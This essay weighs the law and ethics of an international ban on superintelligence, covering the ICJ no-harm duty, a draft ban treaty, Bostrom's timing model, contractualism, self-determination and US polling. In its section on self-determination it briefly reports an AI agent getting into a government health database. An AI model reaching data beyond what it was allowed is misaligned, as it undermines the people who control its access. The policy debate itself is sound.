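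The required standard of care rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm, according to an account of the opinion on Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. When there is a threat of serious or irreversible harm, a state breaches its duty if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks", so it cannot wait for proof. The duty is also part of customary law, which arises from what states do and accept as binding. Mayer (2026), in *The ICJ's application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, points out that it therefore binds states whatever treaties they have joined. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin, in *A landmark climate verdict*, adds that states owe the duty to the international community as a whole, not only to the neighbour that is harmed.

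A rule about dangerous activities already binds states that never signed a treaty accepting it, so the requirement of state consent is less absolute than opponents of a ban sometimes suggest.

But the rule requires a serious effort, not a ban. Verfassungsblog's *Doing the Utmost* explains that it is an obligation of conduct and not of result, so a state that makes this effort can comply even if the harm occurs. Under the climate opinion, states must do their utmost to reduce the danger, which Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes includes action on fossil fuel production. The opinion does not forbid all greenhouse gas emissions. Mayer finds that the court gave little detail about what the customary duty contains. The opinion also concerned the environment, so a court would have to extend it by analogy to a machine that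 kills people.

Supporters of a ban could still argue that due care requires one. If the standard of care rises with the danger, and no known precaution would make superintelligence safe, then the only careful course is not to build it. This is plausible, but a government that disagreed would say that its own safety measures were good enough, and the 2001 articles leave that decision to the state where the activity takes place.

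Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing law requires states to address the risk of extinction from AI, even though most current AI rules deal with matters such as privacy and consumer safety. In their view, the precautionary principle has become a general principle of international law and now covers any existential risk. They also rely on human rights law, which obliges states to take active steps to protect life. They conclude from the two together that a government may not wait until scientists agree on how likely AI is to cause extinction.

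Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the content of the precautionary principle, and the United States has long denied that it is binding law. If their argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, which a government might meet with licences and compulsory testing. That is roughly what the Call for Control and the Paris declaration ask for. A duty on China to restrain Chinese companies is also different from a right of the United States to restrain them if China does not.

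### The draft ban and the countries outside it

The no-harm rule leaves each government to judge its own precautions, so supporters of a ban want a treaty with fixed limits. The draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No one can tell before training whether a model will have that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended.

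It would cap new training runs, and it would also limit further training of existing models to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Runs large enough to need approval could use only techniques on an official list. The halt would last until the dangers had receded. Scher and colleagues suggest that one sign of this would be a research field with a years-long record of solving control problems.

The draft would let people keep using existing models and training small ones. It would also allow exemptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and other uses that officials considered safe, even for training above the general ceiling. A country that wanted AI mainly for its hospitals would therefore lose less than it would under a total ban on AI, though it would still lose any discoveries that only a superintelligence could make.

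These permissions depend on existing models being safe to use. Scher and colleagues say that if developers had already trained a model able to cause a catastrophe, a treaty would have to control its use too, by more invasive means. A ban would therefore have to restrict more the longer governments wait. Such a model may no longer be a remote possibility. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks.

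The United States and China would run the system through the executive council, which could add other members but could act only by consensus. Each of the two countries would have a veto over the technical staff. No member country could start a training run above the monitoring threshold until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site had approved it in writing. Other members could propose amendments, but the council could ignore them, and amendments the council adopted would bind every member. A country might therefore join under one set of rules and later have to obey another it had opposed.

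Scher and colleagues defend this as reflecting who has power over AI, and it would probably make the treaty faster and easier to run. But that does little to explain why Brazil or Nigeria should obey. The two governments with the most advanced AI companies have done more than any others to create the danger, which is a poor reason to let them decide what everyone else may do about it.

Leaving would also be difficult. A member could withdraw with a year's notice, but during that year it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips.

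By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries that never joined. Members would also need authorisation to sell those countries other advanced chips, including the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Scher and colleagues add that members could also stop outsiders from renting AI chips or using AI models over the internet. If an outsider seemed to be building superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and ultimately use force.

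The treaty formally respects state consent because it does not legally bind countries that have not signed. But an outsider would still suffer for doing what the treaty forbids its members to do, and to some extent merely for staying out. The harm principle more easily justifies making a country suffer for the forbidden conduct than for staying out. A government with no plan to build superintelligence might refuse to sign because it will not have Chinese or American inspectors on its soil.

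Scher and colleagues would answer that large numbers of chips are dangerous if nobody can check what they are used for. This is a fair reason to withhold a data centre's worth of AI chips, but a poor reason to restrict a country's supply of phone processors.

### Whether an informed country would refuse

Some supporters of a ban expect that few countries would have to be bound against their will. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers, "Not if they understand the threat." It argues that a superintelligence would kill its makers along with everyone else, so a government that understood this would sign out of fear for its own people. It gives the example of North Korea, which got nuclear weapons despite international opposition but has not used them because it understands that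 it would not survive the war. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, similarly holds that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building such a system.

If superintelligence were certain to kill everyone, the case for binding countries that reject a ban would be hard to dispute. But Scher and colleagues report that experts differ and that many put the risk of extinction at around 10%. Two governments could read the same research and estimate different risks, or agree on the risk and still choose differently. A country with a terrible disease burden, or one that expected to lose a war, might accept a danger that a safe and wealthy country would not. The book's website acknowledges that some state might be reckless enough to try building superintelligence if the odds were 95% for great wealth and power and 5% for universal death, but it says those are not the odds.

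Nuclear weapons are also of limited help as a precedent. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty against their spread, and North Korea joined it and later left. These governments understood what a nuclear bomb does and wanted one for their own protection. A supporter of a ban can reply that a bomb is useful to its owner without being set off, while a superintelligence that nobody controls is useful to no one. The two sides would still disagree about whether someone might control it.

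The reasoning also becomes circular if every refusal counts as proof that a government has not understood, because no country that refuses could then count as informed, whatever its reasons. This can lead to the unpleasant position Mill took in his own book, where he exempted what he called "backward states of society" from his principle and thought despotism legitimate there if it improved them. Supporters of a ban propose nothing of the kind, but a coalition of powerful states that dismissed all dissent as ignorance would be claiming a similar right to decide whose judgement counts.

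It would not be enough to claim that a country would agree to the ban if it knew more, because builders of superintelligence cannot use the same claim to avoid asking the people they endanger.

The prediction that informed countries would agree is also in tension with the argument from externalities. The closer the risk comes to certainty, the less foreign deaths matter to the decision, since even a government that cared only about its own citizens would have enough reason to stop. Counting foreign deaths changes the decision when the risk is moderate and the builders expect to gain a great deal, which is also when a well-informed government might decide to go ahead. Supporters of a ban would do better to admit that such a government could exist, because the harm principle doesn't require those being restrained to agree that they are dangerous.

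## Why some hold that building may go ahead over objections

A government could admit that superintelligence is dangerous and still defend building it over foreign protests. It could argue that building it improves the prospects of the people it endangers, or protects them from other catastrophes. It could also argue that a rival would build it anyway, or that earlier objectors would have blocked inventions their grandchildren were glad to have. People who argue this way deny that objectors have a veto, since vetoes would also stop roads and dams, but they still owe the objectors a justification.

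### Surgery for a fatal condition

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) makes the fullest case based on the prospects of people now alive. Bostrom is a philosopher who helped make extinction from AI a subject of serious research. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. A superintelligence that stayed under control might improve it that much.

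His simplest model compares building now with never building. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If *x* is the chance that building kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

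Most of the paper is about timing. Waiting gives researchers a chance to make superintelligence safer, but people die in the meantime. The table shows the delay that maximises average life expectancy, given the risk of launching today and how fast research reduces it.

| Yearly cut in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
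| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model recommends waiting for as long as another year of research does more good than the year's deaths do harm. By Bostrom's formula, that stops being true once the risk has fallen to

(*d* − *s*) / (*d* + *r*),

where *d* is the yearly death rate now (1/40), *s* is the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *r* is about 0.105 and the result is 19%. The model would therefore launch with nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone, whether the risk had started at 20% or at 80%.

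One assumption makes waiting look more harmful than it is. Spreading 40 years of remaining life evenly implies that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At that rate, under the same formula, it is best to wait until the risk falls to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% yearly progress, the best delay grows from eight months to roughly a decade.

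Bostrom also tries more realistic versions. With a 50% risk that research can't reduce, discounting future years by 3% a year changes the advice from launching at once to never launching. Assuming that life after launch would be twice as good changes it back. In another version, researchers learn fastest once they have a finished system to study, so the best time to pause is between finishing it and releasing it fully, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". That pause usually lasts months or a few years.

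He acknowledges that the paper counts only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work. He also notes that nobody controls the timing as the models assume, and that a real pause could backfire by pushing development into less cooperative states or by hardening into a permanent ban. He concludes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Some readers have drawn stronger conclusions. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in *Import AI 445* "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

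### What the replies to Bostrom found missing

In his hostile reply, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the paper measures how long and how well people would live but mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but he is probably right that few people would accept anything near 19%. One could say that people who refuse the risk are confused about their own interests, but Häggström calls that paternalism.

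Bostrom also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, where Jan Kulveit, among others, replied. Kulveit pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that love for one's children favours waiting while love for one's parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel out. That may be true of families, but no similar consideration offsets the wish for humanity to continue.

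One reader of Bostrom's model calculated how long people could delay superintelligence for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk of catastrophe and 10% yearly safety progress, the best time to launch is after eight months, which gives people 1,120 expected years of life. If they gave up a tenth of those years, they would still expect 1,008 and could wait 11 years. The case for launching after eight months therefore depends on people caring almost nothing about future generations.

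Oliver Habryka went further and compared counting only the living to not caring whom one kills in order to survive. Bostrom had already told Kulveit that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only the living. He replied to Habryka that governments mostly serve their living citizens anyway. That is true of their budgets, but Habryka imagined a world where everyone became infertile and otherwise lived happily, and almost any politician would call that a catastrophe.

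The surgery comparison also depends on there being no safer treatment. Bostrom accepts that if effective anti-ageing medicine seemed close without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years. He never estimates how likely this is, though several readers thought narrower AI systems could do much of the medical work. The draft ban from Scher and colleagues would allow exemptions for medical AI, so this possibility greatly affects how much people would lose under a ban.

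### Protection from other catastrophes

Superintelligence might also make nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other disasters less likely. This argument applies even when future generations are considered, because they too would lose everything if something else destroyed humanity first. Unlike a medicine, the benefit would be hard to keep from outsiders, because a country that prevents a nuclear war prevents it for everyone.

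*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the one-off risk of launching AGI with the risks that build up while the world waits. If launching carries a 3% risk and research cuts that risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 0.3 percentage points. Waiting is then worse if other dangers have more than a 0.3% chance of destroying humanity in that year. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, though he calls all such estimates very speculative.

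A forum post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, argues against accepting such gambles one at a time. If humanity accepted a 1% risk of extinction on 100 occasions, it would have a 63% chance of dying out. The post allows an exception for an AI that convincingly lowered the total risk. One reader replied that apart from AI, nothing is likely to cause literal extinction for decades, since even a terrible war or pandemic would leave survivors. If so, avoiding extinction is a weak reason to hurry. But Bostrom pointed out on LessWrong that a collapse short of extinction would still devastate the people living through it.

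How much superintelligence would protect anyone also depends on how a country builds it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, accept that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements and reduce miscalculation in a crisis. But a race to build superintelligence could encourage governments to automate decisions about nuclear weapons. Each side might also attack while it still could, for fear that the other was about to gain an unbeatable advantage. The safety argument therefore supports cautious building by a country that others trust, and no one is building that way now.

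### If a rival would build anyway

These arguments assume that a country can prevent superintelligence by not building it. Many Americans doubt this. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a US government commission on relations with China recommended trying to reach human-level AI first through an effort like the Manhattan Project. If the United States stopped and a Chinese company built superintelligence a few months later, the girl in the Azerbaijani village would face much the same danger, and Americans would have given up the benefits without protecting her.

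Some add that it matters who builds superintelligence first, because the winner might dominate the world. They would accept some risk of extinction to prevent a permanent tyranny. This is a serious reason for someone who fears one government far more than the other, but a weaker one for a villager who would have no vote under either.

Rendall and colleagues answer that the United States might lose the race or provoke a war by racing, and that humans might lose control whoever won. They also think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American haste could start the race with China that is supposed to justify it. Racing also leaves less time for safety work, so two racing countries are more dangerous than one that builds slowly. It would also make Bostrom's late pause harder to carry out, because a leader can stop safely only while its lead lasts,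 and he puts current leads at a few months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a model in which racing ends in global catastrophe 80% of the time, compared with 6.7% if both sides keep to a 24-month pause. When the model's AI takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, the figures are 87% and 26%. These numbers mostly reflect the dangers the modellers assumed, so they only show how much a joint pause could matter. The model also gives some support to those who favour building, because a pause becomes harder to trust the longer it lasts. After two years of compliance, the trailing side could catch up in under 6 months instead of 12.

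The prospect that rivals would keep building can excuse a country for refusing to stop alone. It can't excuse refusing a joint halt that each side could verify, because the rivals would then stop too. And if the United States and China each build because the other is building, neither gives the people they endanger a justification.

### Inventions that objectors would have stopped

Smallpox vaccination met fierce opposition in the nineteenth century. Some of the fears were reasonable, since early vaccines could pass on other diseases. By 1980 vaccination had wiped out smallpox. If any frightened community had been able to forbid it everywhere, its own descendants would have gone on dying of the disease. People who want to build superintelligence suspect that today's objectors are making the same mistake.

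Bostrom and colleagues think builders should compensate everyone they put at risk, but they warn that making inventors pay for every risk to outsiders, without rewarding them for the benefits to outsiders, may discourage useful experiments more than having no rule. Inventors often can't collect payment for most of the good their inventions do.

This is a good argument against a general right to block new technology, but a much weaker one against a veto limited to projects that might kill everyone. Doctors could withdraw a bad batch of vaccine and learn from the deaths, but nobody could do that after an extinction. People can only look back on the gambles that humanity survived, so the record was bound to look encouraging. Habryka made the related point about Bostrom's paper that if earlier generations had reasoned the same way, they would have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality,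 and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

The argument also fits badly with Bostrom's models. It justifies ignoring an objection by the gains to later generations, whom his models leave out. If descendants count when a technology goes well, they must also count when extinction would prevent them from existing, and in that case a much longer wait is worthwhile.

### Expected benefit to each person

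Contractualism, a theory in moral philosophy, requires that an act be justifiable to each person, which takes more than showing that building raises average life expectancy. Under this theory, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends *ex ante* ("beforehand") contractualism, in which principles are judged by the prospects they give each person before anyone knows the outcome.

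Suppose a disease will kill one child in 100, and a vaccine prevents it but kills one child in 100,000. Among a million children, the vaccine saves 10,000 and kills 10. Nobody can tell beforehand which 10, so every parent has good reason to accept the vaccine, and the health service can justify it to each of them. Builders could make the same argument for superintelligence if it improved everyone's prospects. But under the theory, the strongest individual complaint is decisive, so a large gain for most people can't make up for worsening someone else's prospects.

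Whether someone stands to gain from a launch depends partly on their age. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to each life. A woman of 80 who expects to live eight more years would gain from launching at any risk below 71%, while a child of ten who expects 70 more would gain only below 22%. If people could instead live for 1,400 years, both would gain even at a 90% risk, but the child would have time to wait for better odds. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, sick or poor generally have more reason to want an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. The older woman may even have a stronger complaint against delay than the child has against an early launch, because a ten-year delay would probably remove any chance she has of a longer life, whereas launching early would only lower the child's chance.

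Country and income matter more than age, because the benefits may never arrive. If the girl in Azerbaijan got none of the new medicine and nothing else of value, she would bear the risk for nothing and could reject even a tiny risk. One LessWrong reader imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, which would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours. Bostrom says his paper does not cover differences between the leading country and the rest.

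Bostrom and colleagues suggest that superintelligence could make a country so rich that it could give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life with 0.1% of its national income. Such a low cost would make generosity more likely, but the girl would still depend on someone else's choice. The expected benefit could justify the risk to her only if she had good reason, before the launch, to believe she would receive her share.

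Some contractualists reject Frick's test. Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the test has consequences contractualists would find very hard to accept, and recommends judging principles by their outcomes instead. A reader of Bostrom's paper offered another example against the test, a lottery that would kill a random 97% of humanity and give the other 3% lives of 1,400 years. Almost nobody would permit this lottery, even though each person's prospects beforehand are the same as if superintelligence had a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone such a life.

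Bostrom replied that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable, and that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises. He added that killing people may differ from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave some people far better off than others. These answers are reasonable, but they appeal to things other than each person's expected benefit, so expected benefit alone can't be enough to justify imposing a risk.

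### From benefit to permission

Even if the builders could prove that every person on Earth stood to gain, they would need a further argument for going ahead against people's wishes. Mill's harm principle rules out coercing people for their own good, though it allows others to try to persuade them. Similarly, a surgeon who is sure that an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

The philosopher David Estlund similarly distinguishes being an expert from being the boss in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*. A financial adviser may know what a client should do with her savings, but he still needs her permission to move the money. Estlund calls it a fallacy to infer authority from knowledge. AI researchers may well understand the risks and benefits of superintelligence better than the villagers do, which gives the villagers a reason to listen to them but does not entitle the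 researchers to decide for them. The same applies to experts who want superintelligence banned.

Kulveit objected that Bostrom's analysis, which compares building superintelligence to an operation, gave the patient no say. Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. He therefore never claims that builders may impose the operation. Häggström thinks it shockingly elitist that the paper does not mention consent. Häggström now asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, which goes well beyond the national elections he called for in 2025.

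Builders can reply that they are not coercing anybody. A company that trains a model in Texas gives no orders to a village in Azerbaijan. Mill's objection to paternalism and Estlund's distinction are both about making people do things, so neither directly rules out what the company does. But a factory that poisons the next town's air gives no orders either, and Mill would let society stop it. A company that says it is only minding its own business still has to answer for the danger to others, and if it says the danger is good for them, it is deciding on their behalf. A company or government that controlled a superintelligence might also soon be able to give orders to everyone.

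The builders' stronger reply is that every policy, including delay, imposes some risk. If protests stop the work, some sick people will die who might have lived, and everyone will be exposed for longer to dangers that superintelligence might have removed. The objectors would then have made a choice for other people, as the builders would by going ahead. This argument is convincing if losing a possible cure is as serious as being put in danger, which many people deny. Even then, it shows only that somebody has to choose for everyone, and owning the data centres does not give the builders a better claim to make that choice than the people whose lives depend on it.

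## Why some hold that a people may refuse a ban

A government may reject a ban because it thinks the danger is exaggerated, or because it denies that foreigners have any right to decide which technologies its people develop. The second reason has some support in international law, since most states have agreed that peoples may choose their own path of development and that a treaty does not bind a country that stays out of it.

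### What the law guarantees

The Charter of the United Nations bases friendly relations between nations on "equal rights and self-determination of peoples". It also bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", and a government would cite this clause if the UN told it to close an AI laboratory. The clause would probably not protect the laboratory, because a technology that might kill people on every continent is hardly a domestic matter, and the Charter exempts the Security Council's enforcement measures from the clause. Every member accepted the Council's powers when it joined, so the Council could in principle forbid Brazil or Nigeria to build superintelligence, but the United States, China and the other permanent members could veto a ban on themselves.

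Two human rights covenants of 1966 open with the same article, which gives all peoples the right to "freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". No binding text comes closer to giving peoples a right to choose their own technologies. The United States has ratified only the covenant on civil and political rights, and China only the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), but both have accepted the shared article. The article also forbids depriving a people of "its own means of subsistence", although no country yet depends on superintelligence for its subsistence.

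The covenants deny any state, group or person the right to do something "aimed at the destruction" of other people's rights. This limit does not clearly apply to a company that builds superintelligence to cure diseases and accidentally kills everyone, because the company did not aim to destroy anyone's rights. But every people has the same right of self-determination, and a people that no longer exists cannot pursue any kind of development. The no-harm rule also applies whatever path of development a state has chosen.

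The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Right to Development* (1986) gives states a duty to cooperate in "eliminating obstacles to development". A dissenting government could call an embargo on AI chips such an obstacle. However, the declaration also asks states to do their utmost to achieve disarmament "under effective international control" and to spend the savings on development, particularly in poorer countries. A ban with inspectors would fit this model if it also came with help for the countries that gave something up. The draft from Scher and colleagues fits it badly where it would restrict an outsider's supply of phone processors.

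The declaration is not a treaty. Subedi's UN note *Declaration on the Right to Development* reports that 146 states voted for it, eight abstained and only the United States voted against, and that states and scholars still dispute what it requires. African states had already included the right in a treaty, their 1981 human rights charter. Kenya could therefore appeal to a right to development more convincingly than the United States, whose government rejected the idea from the start.

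The economic covenant also recognises everyone's right to "enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications", which bears more directly on AI, and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25 on science and economic, social and cultural rights* (2020) interprets this as a right to take part in science as well as to receive its products. On this interpretation, which is influential but not binding, free medicine from abroad would not fully compensate a country that could no longer do the research itself.

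The committee accepts limits on the right to science if they have a basis in law, promote the general welfare, restrict people no more than necessary and do more good than harm. The standard is especially strict for limits on what scientists may study, such as a ban on research into better training algorithms. Supporters of a ban would have to show that licences and inspections could not give the same protection. This is the same dispute as over Mill's register of poisons, and it also depends on whether anyone can make superintelligence safe.

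The committee has already considered one worldwide restriction on research, the international drug treaties that make it hard to study substances such as cannabis. It found that some of the classifications behind the treaties had little scientific support. Without calling for an end to the treaties, it asked governments to review their policies regularly and to justify the restrictions on research. A ban on superintelligence could meet that standard too, if someone kept checking whether the danger still justified it. The committee also says that AI and similar technologies need global regulation, because a patchwork of national rules would perpetuate the technological gap between countries.

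The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, gives a dissenting country its clearest protection. Under the Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state unless that state accepts them in writing, so a country that never signs a ban cannot violate it. The ban could still bind outsiders as customary law if enough states came to treat it as a general legal duty, though international lawyers usually exempt a state that has objected from the beginning.

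The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties gives less protection to a country that signs reluctantly. A treaty is void if a state joined because of an unlawful threat or use of force, but the convention doesn't mention economic pressure, although a group of developing countries wanted it included. A poor country that signed a ban because it needed computer chips would therefore have to obey it. It might also have to obey later amendments that it opposed. Amendments normally bind only the members that accept them, but a treaty can set a different rule, as the draft ban does.

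The law therefore protects a state's refusal to sign a ban much better than it protects building superintelligence, because a state that lawfully stays outside the ban can still breach the no-harm rule by what it does.

### The technological cage

A government may also refuse a ban because it expects the ban to keep its country weak. AI came up in 128 of 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Pakistan supported slowing down frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, asked for a UN convention on AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, proposed a global AI hub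 so that no country would miss out on the basic benefits. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, complained that a handful of companies were racing ahead and bypassing the UN, according to China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

These leaders were asking for access to AI, fair rules or a part in writing them. Poorer countries have the most sympathetic reasons for refusing a ban, but two permanent members of the Security Council, the United States and Russia, resisted international control more firmly. At the Council's meeting on 23 September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's delegate said that each state should decide for itself how to keep AI under human control (Shang and Tan (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency).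 Kratsios also said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation notes.

In a more extreme version of Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping, other countries are permanently prevented from developing advanced technology of their own, even if they receive medicines and money in return for good behaviour. The first country to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to stop others from following, just as the early nuclear powers promoted a treaty against the spread of their weapons. That treaty restricted only weapons, whereas a monopoly on superintelligence would limit other countries' ability to invent.

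This argument assumes that the builders keep control of what they build. If they lose control, Americans and Chinese will be no better off than Pakistanis. The argument also counts against a ban only with the added premise that those who write the ban could take away people's freedom too.

The draft from Scher and colleagues gives some grounds for that suspicion. Under its ceiling on training, a country that had never trained a model like the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 could not lawfully do so while the ban lasted, but the American and Chinese companies would keep theirs. If the two governments eventually agreed to lift the ban, their companies would probably restart with the most experienced engineers and the most chips.

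Still, a ban would leave Pakistan roughly as far behind as it is now, and Pakistan could download DeepSeek-R1 like anyone else. If an American or Chinese company built superintelligence and kept control of it, the gap could become impossible to close. A country with no realistic chance of building it first should prefer a ban that everyone obeys to a race it will lose. The fear of being held back is a good reason to demand better terms, or proof that the United States and China have really stopped, but a poor reason to reject every ban.

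French President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that a race to develop frontier models was already under way and that France intended to take part, China Daily reports. A government that expects to catch up loses more from a freeze than one that does not. Macron also wanted every region to have its own computing power and AI models. This would make countries less dependent on the United States and China, but more of them could one day build superintelligence, which would make any ban harder to enforce. The safer proposal in the Call for Control would give every region access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, according to the President of the Republic of Finland, so that more countries could at least judge the danger for themselves.

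### Two ideas of self-determination

Whether these complaints justify refusing a ban depends on what self-determination is for. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young distinguished two answers in *Self-determination as non-domination* (2005).

On the usual view, self-determination means that a people has sole authority over its own affairs and outsiders must not interfere. Young thought this gave weak countries too little protection, because a powerful neighbour can dominate them without interfering. The United States, she argued, rarely interferes in Mexico's internal government, yet American policies and companies limit what Mexicans can choose. Non-interference also leaves a government or an ethnic majority free to dominate people inside the country's borders.

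Young proposed non-domination instead. Under this principle, outsiders should normally leave a people alone, but they may demand to negotiate if its actions harm them. Peoples whose actions affect one another should join a common body as equals to settle such claims and deal with shared problems. That body may override a people's independence to stop that people from dominating another people or its own members. Weak or poor peoples should also get enough support to take part properly.

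The table applies both views to a country that wants to build superintelligence and to one that faces a ban.

| | A country that wants to build | A country that faces a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | May build at home without consulting anyone. | May refuse the ban, but cannot complain if others refuse to sell it chips. |
| Non-domination | Must negotiate with the peoples it endangers and accept joint decisions. | Must accept a ban that it helped to decide as an equal, but may refuse one that others wrote for it. |

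Non-interference is of limited use to Pakistan. It lets Pakistan reject a ban, but it also lets the United States withhold its chips, since what a country sells is its own affair. It gives Pakistan no say over what American companies build. A defender of non-interference could reply that a risk of extinction is itself an interference in every country. That is plausible, but it means that no country may build superintelligence without the others' permission, so it doesn't help a country that refuses a ban because it wants to build.

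Non-domination gives Pakistan a stronger complaint against the draft ban, which would let the United States and China ignore other members' amendments. It would also give Pakistan a claim against the companies. Australia already has a small claim of this kind. According to the Center on International Cooperation, its prime minister disclosed in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. But Pakistan could not rely on non-domination and also keep an unlimited right to refuse. If other peoples gave it a fair part in the decision and the joint body chose a ban, Pakistan would have to comply.

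Young was writing about peoples who live side by side. Her main example was Israelis and Palestinians, who share water and an economy, and she offered her proposal as an ideal to guide thinking, not as a peace plan. The village in Azerbaijan has almost no dealings with San Francisco. But Young required a common body because peoples affect one another, and superintelligence would affect everyone, wherever they live.

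A people may also need the full powers of a sovereign state to protect itself from domination. *Politics of Difference and Nationalism* objects that Young's support for group autonomy seems to lead to the nationalism she rejected. Pakistan might reasonably hesitate to give up its right to refuse before the promised body exists and has shown that it treats weak members fairly. That is a reason to build the body soon, since countries now have little basis for trusting it.

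### Who speaks for a people

Young modeled self-determination on Indigenous peoples, most of whom want to control their own land and resources but do not want a separate state. Their position shows that a people can be distinct from the government that signs treaties for it, and the law handles this distinction poorly. The 1966 covenants give peoples the right of self-determination, but the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* does not require a people's consent to a treaty. Under the convention, a state generally cannot escape a treaty by showing that its government broke domestic law in agreeing to it, unless the breach was obvious and fundamental.

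In the United States, the government and the public seem to disagree. Trump told the General Assembly that his country would encourage AI, "not rein it in". A year earlier, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It found that 64% opposed developing, under current conditions, AI that would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". That includes the 30% who said that nobody should ever develop it and the 34% who would allow it only after developers had shown that it was safe and controllable. Another 16% would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the pollster classed a further 16% as ambiguous.

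The Future of Life Institute, which released the poll with its petition, overstated these results. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, according to Hardin. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". But the other 95% include people who were content with normal commercial development and people who had no clear view.

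Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports similar results from another American survey, which polled 1,509 adults between 30 July and 4 August 2025 and had a margin of error of 3.1 points. Verasight told respondents that some experts had proposed a temporary pause, "until stronger regulations are in place", on AI that could "outperform humans at most tasks". About 67% supported the idea, 16% did not and 17% were unsure. The question did not mention any experts who opposed a pause.

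The wording of a poll question can affect the result. In 2023, Rethink Priorities asked about pausing some AI research, mentioned that technology leaders disagreed, and estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause. The polling company YouGov had found 58% to 61% support with slightly different questions. But one of YouGov's questions also included a statement from opponents, and 60% still supported a pause, so mentioning disagreement does not explain the whole gap.

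More basically, people may have no settled opinion to report. Rethink Priorities worried about "pseudo-opinions", which respondents make up on the spot when asked. Bryson Gillette describes Americans' knowledge of AI as "broad, but not deep" and found that 44% had used AI tools barely or not at all. Some answers were also hard to reconcile. Among people who worked in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

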